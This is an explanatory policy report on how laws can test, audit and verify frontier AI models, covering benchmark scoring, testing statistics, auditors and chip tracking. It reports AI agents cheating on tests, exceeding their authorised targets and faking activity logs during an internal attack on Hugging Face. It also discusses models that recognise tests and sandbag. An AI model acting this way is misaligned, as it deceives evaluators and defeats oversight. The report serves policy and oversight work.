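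A law with a 24-hour threshold would not have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual scoring rule, which counts cheating as failure, but would have applied under the other two rules. The usual rule makes sense if the law concerns legitimate engineering work, because a model that steals an answer hasn't shown that it can do the job. But if the feared harm is an agent that breaks out of its limits, finding a hidden answer is part of the dangerous skill, and scoring it as a failure would make the most worrying model look weaker. A standard's scoring rule has to fit the harm the law addresses, and evaluators should report the rate of cheating separately.

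The test harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. The foundation scores a model by how many actions it needs compared with people who tried the same games. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories, which is how OpenAI designed its models to work.

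The memory affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best score in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same two features switched on. OpenAI had an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its point.

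Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The Standard harness treats all companies' models alike, which suits a ranking. The Provider Adapter comes closer to what a customer can get from the finished product, which should matter more for a law about dangerous capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the other harness. A regulator who compared scores across harnesses in this way would greatly exaggerate the difference between the two models.

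A benchmark can also contain faulty questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems taken from real projects. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI picked the problems most likely to be faulty, so the rate for the whole benchmark may be lower, but at least 82 of the 500, or 16%, were faulty. A model that solved every problem correctly could have scored as little as 84%. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, so a threshold of 90% might have caught a model that remembered the solutions and missed one that was better at programming.

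FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had similar trouble. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, released a corrected version that fixed errors in 42% of the problems. If a law had relied on the old version, companies that narrowly crossed a threshold would have had good reason to challenge their results. A legal standard needs a way to report faulty questions, a person who decides whether to remove them, and a rule on whether old scores change.

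### How many runs a threshold needs

A model's answers vary from run to run, so ten runs of a test give only an estimate of the true success rate. If the agent in the network example reads the file in three of ten runs, the observed rate p̂ is 30%, but many true rates p could have produced that result.

The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, keeps every p that is reasonably compatible with the observation. Over n independent runs, the observed rate typically varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% interval keeps the values of p that lie within 1.96 standard deviations of p̂:

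(p̂ − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p)/n

With p̂ = 0.3 and n = 10, this rearranges to

1.384p² − 0.984p + 0.09 ≤ 0

The equation's two solutions are p = 0.108 and p = 0.603, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. The model's true value of p could be well below the 20% threshold or about three times as high as the threshold.

If the agent fails all ten times, the calculation is easier. A model with true success rate p fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)^10. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

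(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259

If a model fails all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, using a one-sided 95% confidence bound. Ten runs are therefore too few to establish, at that confidence level, that the rate is below the 20% threshold.

The same equation gives the number of runs a developer would need. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below a threshold T, the developer needs at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − T) failures in a row.

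| Threshold | Runs needed if the model never succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimum figures, and tests this short would often fail a reasonably safe model. A model with a true success rate of 10%, well below the 20% threshold, has only a 23% chance of getting through 14 runs without a success. A fairer test would use 82 runs and allow up to ten successes. A model right at the threshold would then pass less than 5% of the time, and a model at 10% would pass about 81% of the time. For a 1% threshold, distinguishing a model at the limit from one at half the limit with similar reliability takes roughly 2,000 runs. If each run costs $500, the test costs $1 million. A frontier developer can afford that, but a legislature should know how much testing a 1% threshold requires before writing it into law.

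Another limit of repeating a task is that it measures the model's performance only on that task, while the law is usually about a whole class of tasks. Suppose an evaluator runs ten tasks 30 times each, and half of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks. By the standard formula for clustered data, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, so adding tasks would help much more than adding runs. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report on evaluation statistics, recommend statistical models that separate these sources of variation and estimate each question's difficulty.

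Repeated testing can invalidate any of these calculations. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% has a 4.4% chance of failing 14 times in a row. If the developer repeats the whole test 20 times, the chance of getting that result at least once rises to 59%, and the developer could report only that result. A standard should therefore make the developer register each test before running it and keep every result, because a regulator might otherwise never learn about the other 19 tests.

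### Models that recognise a test

Confidence intervals assume that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model with this ability might behave well only during tests, or deliberately perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Either behaviour could arise without anything like human cunning if training rewarded it in situations that resemble tests.

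In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models records of AI interactions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The human comparison group scored 0.92. This shows that a model could often spot a test when asked, but not that it changed its behaviour as a result. The models tested are also old by now. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

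A good result is therefore harder to interpret than a bad one. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Astra may have been much better behaved, but it may also have been better at recognising this kind of test.

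More runs wouldn't help if a model hides an ability in every test, because even 3,000 runs would produce a very precise estimate of the wrong number. METR made a related point about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose misbehaviour was reassuringly easy to see. It said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR said that checking this requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't provide. A standard can at least require evaluators to look for signs that a model knows it is being tested and to compare test results with its behaviour in actual use. When the two differ, the regulator should trust the record of actual use.

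### Training compute as a substitute

Legislators have mostly avoided these problems by setting thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53's threshold is 10^26. The EU presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25, but a developer can argue that its model is an exception.

A common estimate of training compute for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. It would be over the EU's threshold and under California's.

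This calculation appeals to legislators because a developer can do it before training starts. The result doesn't depend on a test harness or a rule about cheating, and a model can't sandbag it. Two engineers with the same records should get nearly the same number.

But the number measures how much compute went into a model, while the law is about what the model can do. Better methods let developers get the same ability from less compute. Bengio and colleagues also found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model do more computing while it works on an answer. SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning, but no training threshold can count the compute used when a customer runs the model. With the same training compute, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort in ARC Prize's Standard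 harness.

Compute is a reasonably good basis for deciding which models need testing, since most very capable models have used a lot of it, but a poor one for deciding which models are too dangerous to release. A legislature that uses a compute threshold to select models for testing should also let the regulator add smaller models that do unexpectedly well in tests. Otherwise, the threshold will miss the models whose developers used compute most efficiently.

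### Fixed tests and changing models

When a law fixes the test, companies know in advance what they have to pass, regulators can compare this year's models with last year's, and courts can check whether an official applied the rule equally to two competitors. If each developer designs its own test, it can choose one that makes its model look safe, and nobody can tell whether a result of 15% at one company is better or worse than 25% at another.

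However, capability tests don't stay useful for long, because they can't be used to distinguish between new models once all of them score near the maximum. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, as Willison noted. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and Astra reached 62.7% in the same Standard harness by September. OpenAI also claimed that Astra had reached the ceiling of FrontierMath's hardest tier, with a score of 98%.

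Saturation matters less for a danger threshold than for a ranking. If every frontier model can break into the simulated network, and success there predicts success against real networks, then they are all dangerous and the rule should cover them. The threshold should not move just because many models exceed it. A regulator should replace the test only if evidence shows that it predicts the harm poorly, for example if models that pass it easily still fail against networks with human defenders.

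Companies can also train to the test. They might train a model on an ordinary benchmark's questions, or very similar ones, to raise its score. If the test measures dangerous capabilities, they want a low score and could train the model to fail or refuse the regulator's particular tasks while leaving the underlying skill intact. Keeping the questions hidden makes both harder. NIST announced an evaluation programme in July 2026 that keeps its test data away from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The programme starts with models that interpret images in quantum science, genomics and public safety video, so it doesn't yet cover the dangers that frontier laws target.

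Hidden tests make faulty questions harder to find, though. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public. Epoch keeps most of FrontierMath private, so outsiders had little chance of spotting its errors. An independent group with access to the hidden questions could check them, as long as its members didn't also advise the companies taking the test.

NIST has worked on both fixed and flexible methods. In August 2026 it proposed a framework that helps organisations build their own evaluations from a set of tests, replacing what ANSI (2026), the American standards association, described as "one-size-fits-all tests". This flexibility suits a hospital choosing software, because it knows its patients and wants the test to resemble its own work. It is less suitable when a developer is seeking permission to release a model, since the developer gains from choosing an easy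 test. Singer and colleagues want to combine flexibility with independent accountability, and concluded that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

It is probably best to fix the procedure in law and let the regulator change the tests. The law can specify how many runs a claim needs, how to treat cheating and which harness to use, and it can require developers to register every test in advance. The regulator can keep a list of current tests and run each new one alongside the old one for a few months, so that people can still compare scores across the change. The tests probably shouldn't go into a harmonised standard, because the EU's first one for AI took almost three and a half years from request to legal effect, while the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark lasted about six months.

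## Independent auditors: what they check, what they can see and who pays them

Developers usually test their own models, and they make more money if the models pass. An independent auditor is an outside organisation that checks what a developer claims about its models and safety practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders have less reason to approve a model in time for its launch, and may question assumptions that a close-knit team has stopped noticing. It cites government testers in the US and UK, who found problems in models before release that the developers then fixed. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from an audit requirement, but this doesn't reduce the developers' own conflict of interest.

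### Following the procedure, repeating the test and judging the risk

"Audit" can mean three different jobs. In the earlier example of the simulated break-in, suppose a developer has promised not to release any agent that succeeds in 20% or more of attempts. It reports eight successes in 82 attempts, about 10%, and releases the agent.

A compliance auditor checks whether the developer followed its own procedure. The auditor confirms that the developer carried out all 82 runs before the release, tested the version it later released, and reported every run. The auditor can do this from records without using the model.

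An evaluator who repeats the test with better tools for the agent might get 30%. The compliance auditor could still be right that the developer followed its procedure exactly, because the procedure may understate what the model can do.

A risk assessor judges whether the remaining danger is acceptable, given the developer's filters and monitoring and the defences of likely victims. An outside auditor can say whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. But how much risk to accept is a political choice, so the law should set the limit and the auditor should say whether the model is within it.

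Confusing these jobs can give a company more credit than it has earned. A developer with a weak framework could pass a compliance audit every year while selling a dangerous model.

### What each kind of access can prove

An auditor with "black-box" access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on this. Black-box tests can show that a model does something dangerous, but a clean result may only mean that the auditor didn't find the right input. An auditor with "white-box" access also has the weights and can examine the model's internal calculations, search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards, or train the model a little further to see whether an ability it seemed to lack appears.

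*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Such access produces evidence about the actual system, works whatever the model's internal design, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. According to the paper, the results also reflect how the system would behave in practice. This claim is weaker for frontier models, which may recognise when they are being tested, and it assumes that the developer gives the auditor the same model it gives customers.

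| What the auditor can use | A claim this can support | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | The product on sale refused our harmful requests | The model may be dangerous if someone gets past its filters |
| The model without its safeguards | We couldn't get the model to break into the network in three weeks | The model may be hiding the ability, or better methods may bring it out |
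| The model's written reasoning and its weights | We found no sign that the model held back, and further training didn't bring out the ability | The company may have another, more dangerous model |
| Staff, logs and records of computing use | The company ran the tests it reported and followed its release procedure | Somebody may have withheld or falsified records |

Auditors need access to the model as well as to staff and logs. They need the model to judge whether the company's tests were any good, and the logs to check whether it skipped any. Incomplete information also makes results hard to interpret. METR said it had only "limited access" to information about OpenAI's o3 model, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*.

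Brundage and colleagues turn the argument about access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far to trust an audit:

- **AAL-1** takes a few weeks to a few months and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor tests several versions of one system, with its safety filters on and off, but largely takes the company's word for everything else.
- **AAL-2** takes months and costs $1 million or more. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, interviews staff, reads internal records and checks that the company has deployed the same model it submitted.
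- **AAL-3** lasts for years and gives auditors the weights of every model and the right to examine any decision. It should catch most concealment.
- **AAL-4** is meant to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors. It adds hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several audit teams that don't depend on one another.

The cost estimates are very uncertain, as the paper admits. In January 2026 it rated AAL-1 as achievable immediately, AAL-2 as achievable by the middle of the year, and the two higher levels as not yet feasible. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

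An AAL-2 auditor who checks only a sample can easily miss a small amount of cheating. Suppose a company has run 200 evaluations and manipulated four of them, and the auditor repeats 20 chosen at random. The chance that all four fall outside the sample is

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) ≈ 0.65

The auditor therefore has only about a 35% chance of repeating any of the four manipulated tests. To raise this to 95%, the auditor would have to repeat 105 of the 200 tests. The calculation assumes that the list of 200 is complete and that the company has no say in the sample. If the company can choose which tests the auditor repeats, it will leave out the four it manipulated.

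An accurate audit of one system can also give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers have many models at once, including internal ones with broader permissions than the public product. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Even a thorough audit of ChatGPT, for example, would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were in an internal test.

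### What the laws require so far

California's legislators have repeatedly proposed mandatory audits and then removed them. SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030, but its supporters dropped the requirement to address objections, according to the California Assembly analysis. SB 813 and AB 1405, which completed their passage on September 9, 2026, regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire them.

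SB 813 creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for approving IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. Applicants must show technical expertise and propose their own tests and methods. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed a June version of the bill that would have created a commission to set common standards, but the final law includes neither the commission nor the standards. Two IVOs could therefore test the same model differently, at least until the agency's working groups agree on a more uniform approach. The law requires these groups to include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

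AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor and refer a case to the Attorney General. In September, Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* brought the preparations forward, with deadlines of May 1, 2027 for the IVO criteria and December 1, 2027 for the register. It did not change the start date of the ban on unregistered auditors.

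Illinois made audits compulsory, though only from 2028. Under SB 315, as the legislature passed it, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and give them all the materials reasonably necessary. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The Attorney General and the state's emergency agency can read the report, and the public gets a summary. This is mainly a compliance audit, since the committee's list of required contents doesn't include new tests of the model or a judgment on whether its risks are acceptable. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI.

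Two federal proposals would license auditors. The Great American AI Act, which two members of the House released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would make large developers hire a licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework was adequate and whether it complied with the law, and a federal centre could pass its findings to the Attorney General. The other proposal, the FRONTIER Act, also includes emergency powers over models. Neither had become law by late November 2026.

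Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator works inside a company and can watch a model during training and testing, which is when the Hugging Face attack happened. But no law requires either company to keep its promise or specifies what the evaluators must be allowed to see. In his order, Newsom asked state officials to consider requiring large developers to embed IVOs in their laboratories.

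None of these US audit requirements was in force by late November 2026, and California hadn't reached its deadline for saying who could become an IVO. Companies accepted an auditor in the White House Accord, but only voluntarily. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that the EU's scientific panel of 60 experts has been in place since June 1. The panel doesn't routinely audit companies, but it can issue an alert about a dangerous model, which allows the European Commission to start investigating.

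### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

SB 813 lets an IVO accept market-rate payment from the developer it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But the developer can still decide not to hire the auditor again after a harsh report. If an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%, publishing that report costs the auditor an expected $400,000 in the next year alone.

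Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Part of this pressure is financial, but auditors also need the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public, so even those with independent funding have a reason to stay on good terms.

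METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than 70,000 messages, although a version of that model had taken part in the attack. They couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. The free credits didn't stop METR from publishing findings that embarrassed OpenAI, including that the agents had faked activity logs. The greater weakness was METR's dependence on OpenAI for both its funding and its main tool.

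The prospect of a job at the audited company can also influence an auditor. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends. The law also bans relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, but this general ban is harder to enforce than a fixed waiting period.

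Such moves are common because the field is small. Since working on the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53 by Singer and colleagues, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but they mean that an auditor may be hoping to work for the company they are auditing. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves in both directions.

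California's November report proposes a stronger remedy. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state should set the standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. IVOs would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or expertise. They would also give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Most importantly, the report asks the state to consider having officials assign auditors to companies, which would stop developers from rewarding friendly auditors with more work or replacing critical ones. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

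Pollution control offers good evidence for assigning auditors to companies rather than letting companies choose them. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced it. The rechecking may be difficult to copy for AI, because two laboratories testing the same system may disagree for legitimate reasons, whereas a second engineer can measure a chimney again with the same instrument. Officials would also need to know enough about AI to choose a competent auditor.

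The same report suggests funding CalCompute, the state's planned public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. This would widen the price gap between thorough and cursory audits. A levy on developers' revenue could raise the same money without giving developers another reason to prefer cursory audits. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal included government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that they wouldn't depend financially on any one developer.

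### How far the comparison with accountants goes

Public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, so this arrangement doesn't make an audit worthless, but it can fail badly. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work outside the audit. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. In 2002 Congress restricted the other services that auditors can sell to their clients, moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the board, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work.

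Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. SB 813 lets California suspend an IVO that breaks the rules, but it doesn't require the state to inspect a sample of completed audits. Without inspections, officials may not learn that an auditor was careless until something goes wrong.

Financial auditors also have advantages that AI auditors lack. An accountant who doubts a company's cash balance can ask its bank. A cloud provider could confirm how much computing it sold to an AI developer, but no outside party can do this for a developer with its own data centres. Accountants also work from detailed common rules. Without such rules, METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating.

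AI audits also go out of date faster than financial audits. A financial audit covers a year that is over, but a developer can remove a filter or give a model new tools the day after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. They would combine yearly reviews of what changes slowly, such as management, with new reviews after major releases and constant automated monitoring of the models in use. An annual audit like the one in Illinois provides only the yearly review.

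### Secrets, expertise and liability

Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets, and stolen weights would let a thief run the model without its safeguards. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored devices instead of taking the weights away, and a company can divide sensitive material so that no single auditor sees everything. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and UK AISI used secure hardware to protect the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer. The trial used only small systems that weren't in commercial use. Even with these precautions, some risk would remain, as it does when a company shares its weights with its own employees. Confidentiality rules shouldn't let a company hide criticism. Anthropic's June proposal would stop evaluators from disclosing technical secrets but generally leave them free to criticise the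 company's conduct.

The shortage of qualified auditors is a more serious problem. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". METR's investigation partly supports this claim, since METR had to rely on a suspect AI model to do most of the reading. Money is less of an obstacle. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $20 billion in annual revenue about 26 minutes of sales. State officials estimated in 2025 that running an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). A legal requirement with a delayed start, like Illinois's, gives people a reason to enter the profession. If it starts before there are enough auditors, companies will buy superficial audits from whoever is available.

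Critics also fear that a company could use a certificate to escape responsibility for harm. This was a reasonable objection to the original version of SB 813. The March 2025 version gave developers civil immunity for harm from a model that an approved private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A developer would have had a strong incentive to look for the most lenient certifier, and people harmed by its model could have been left without compensation.

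The final law removed the immunity. If someone sues a developer for harm, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can use a favourable audit to argue that it took reasonable care, and the victim can argue that the auditor saw too little or that the developer ignored its warnings. An audit that states what the auditor could and couldn't see would help a court decide how much weight to give it.

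## Checking and limiting AI computation through chips and data centres

Outsiders cannot confirm how much computing a developer does in its own data centres, but the chips could provide evidence of it. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of chips or data centres that show where computing happens and what it consists of, or that stop it.

A chip, unlike a model's weights, is a physical object that can only be in one place. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, in sites that need a lot of power and cooling. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed monitoring chips to verify rules on training, counted fewer than two dozen factories in the world with the precision to make them.

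A company training a model to design medicines uses the same chips as one training a model to attack computer networks. Only the code and data differ, so a regulator has to find the chips and then learn what they have been computing, which is much harder than finding them.

### Where the chips are

A chip registry lists who owns every advanced AI chip. Shavit would track each silicon wafer from the factory through cutting and packaging, and make whoever last held it responsible for anything that went missing. The registry would then record each finished chip's serial number and owner. Owners would report sales and breakages, and inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips.

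*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) found no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. But an international registry of chip owners is still only a proposal, and it would fail whenever owners lied about resales. Smugglers often have a shell company in a country such as Malaysia import the chips legally, relabel them and ship them to China, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The shell company then disappears, but the registry would still list it as the owner.

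A location check would catch this. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key that only it holds, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a signed reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can only delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away. Even with a radio link at the full speed of light, the limit would be 750 kilometres.

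The check fails if somebody extracts the secret key and puts it in another machine in Malaysia, which can then reply for the smuggled chip. It can also raise false alarms, since a slow network makes an honest owner's chip look distant. An unplugged chip doesn't reply at all, so the regulator needs a rule for how long an owner can leave a message unanswered.

Transformer reported that developers of the technique had demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100 chips. Barnett and colleagues were more pessimistic in July 2025, listing hardware-based location tracking among technologies without working prototypes. Companies have since moved faster than that rating suggests. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Nvidia said on November 30, 2026 that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track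 chips' locations for US government audits. An industry group that includes Nvidia had previously called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Because Fleet Intelligence is software, chip owners may find it easier to subvert than a check built into the chip.

The proposed US Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported.

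The Senate included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it by early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final bill, Eastland reported. As of December 4, Congress still had to pass the bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. However, a year earlier Nvidia had lobbied, with White House support, to remove a related chip measure from the annual defence bill.

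Even if the Act passes, it will only help to show where chips are. Location checks would not detect a Chinese company renting Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, because the chips would be where they should be. Legislators have proposed separate measures on remote access, including provisions in the AI Overwatch Act, which is in the same defence bill.

### What the chips have been doing

Of existing technologies, attestation comes closest to checking the computation itself. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip. When the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of the software loaded onto it, signs the hash with that key and sends it to whoever is checking. If the hash matches one on an approved list, the checker knows which software the chip has loaded. Nvidia sells chips with a form of attestation, mainly for customers who want proof that a cloud provider can't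 read their data.

A checker can use a hash to identify a known program, but not to learn what an unfamiliar one does. An approved training program can also produce a harmless or a dangerous model, depending on the data. Attestation is more useful for checking whether a customer is using the model an auditor tested, a narrower question that Reuel and colleagues left open, because the checker can compare hashes of the two sets of weights.

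Attestation also depends on the owner not tampering with the chip. Shavit accepts hardware specialists' view that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat these protections. But most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide, so inspectors could open a random sample of chips and look for it, especially if manufacturers used tamper-evident packaging. A government might also suspect a foreign chipmaker of building in a secret way around the checks. Publishing the security component's design would help, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use a shared open design called Caliptra.

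To find out what a chip did last month, Shavit proposes training records that an inspector can partly recompute:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, the chip's built-in software copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. The owner keeps the copy, and the chip stores a hash of it that the owner can't alter.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints of the weights.
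3. An inspector reads the hash from a chip, and the developer has to provide a transcript that leads to the matching weights.
4. The inspector picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats only the training between them, and checks that the results are close to the recorded ones.

The copying has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights beforehand. The results only have to be close because tiny variations in hardware make two identical training runs drift apart. If W is the recorded checkpoint and W′ the recomputed one, the inspector accepts the record when

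‖W − W′‖ < ε

where ε is a small allowance for this drift. The work takes place on a group of isolated computers that both sides trust, so the inspector learns the outcome without seeing the developer's data. An authentic transcript shows how much compute the run used and whether the data included code for cyberattacks. The inspector can also test the finished model.

The method fails if the developer can forge a transcript. For example, it could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. To prevent this, Shavit proposes making every run start from random weights generated from a short number that the inspector can check. The rules could also require the developer to commit to its data before training, when it can't know which weights the chip will copy. But researchers have broken earlier methods of proving a model's training history, and Shavit leaves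 a secure and efficient method as an unsolved problem, so the scheme is still a research proposal. It also needs a low overhead, since developers would resist 20% much more than 1%.

Another problem is that scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way to tell training from other jobs. Some chips would need an exemption, at least at first. The guarantee would then cover only the chips whose owners had agreed to monitoring.

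### Licences that expire

Under offline licensing, a chip stops working, or runs very slowly, unless its owner regularly obtains a new licence from a regulator. The licence is a short signed message that names the chip and allows it a certain amount of computing. The chip checks the signature, deducts from this allowance as it works, and stops when the allowance runs out. The owner can load the licence from a memory stick, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

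A licensing system for AI chips is still a proposal, although some of the parts exist. James Petrie described a basic version in 2024 that manufacturers might be able to add to existing chips with a software update. Nvidia used similar built-in software to limit cryptocurrency mining on some gaming chips, but in 2021 it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. Such a system would have the same weakness, so chips would need to reject any older manufacturer-signed software that lacks the licence check.

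The length of a chip's licence determines how quickly a regulator can stop the chip. If licences last 30 days and expire on evenly spread dates, a regulator who stops renewing them will have stopped half the chips after 15 days and all of them after 30. That might be enough for a planned halt to training, but it is far too slow for an emergency, when the data centre's operator can cut the power instead. With one-day licences, the regulator could stop every chip within a day, but a one-day outage at its office would also stop software that should keep running, such as a hospital's patient software.

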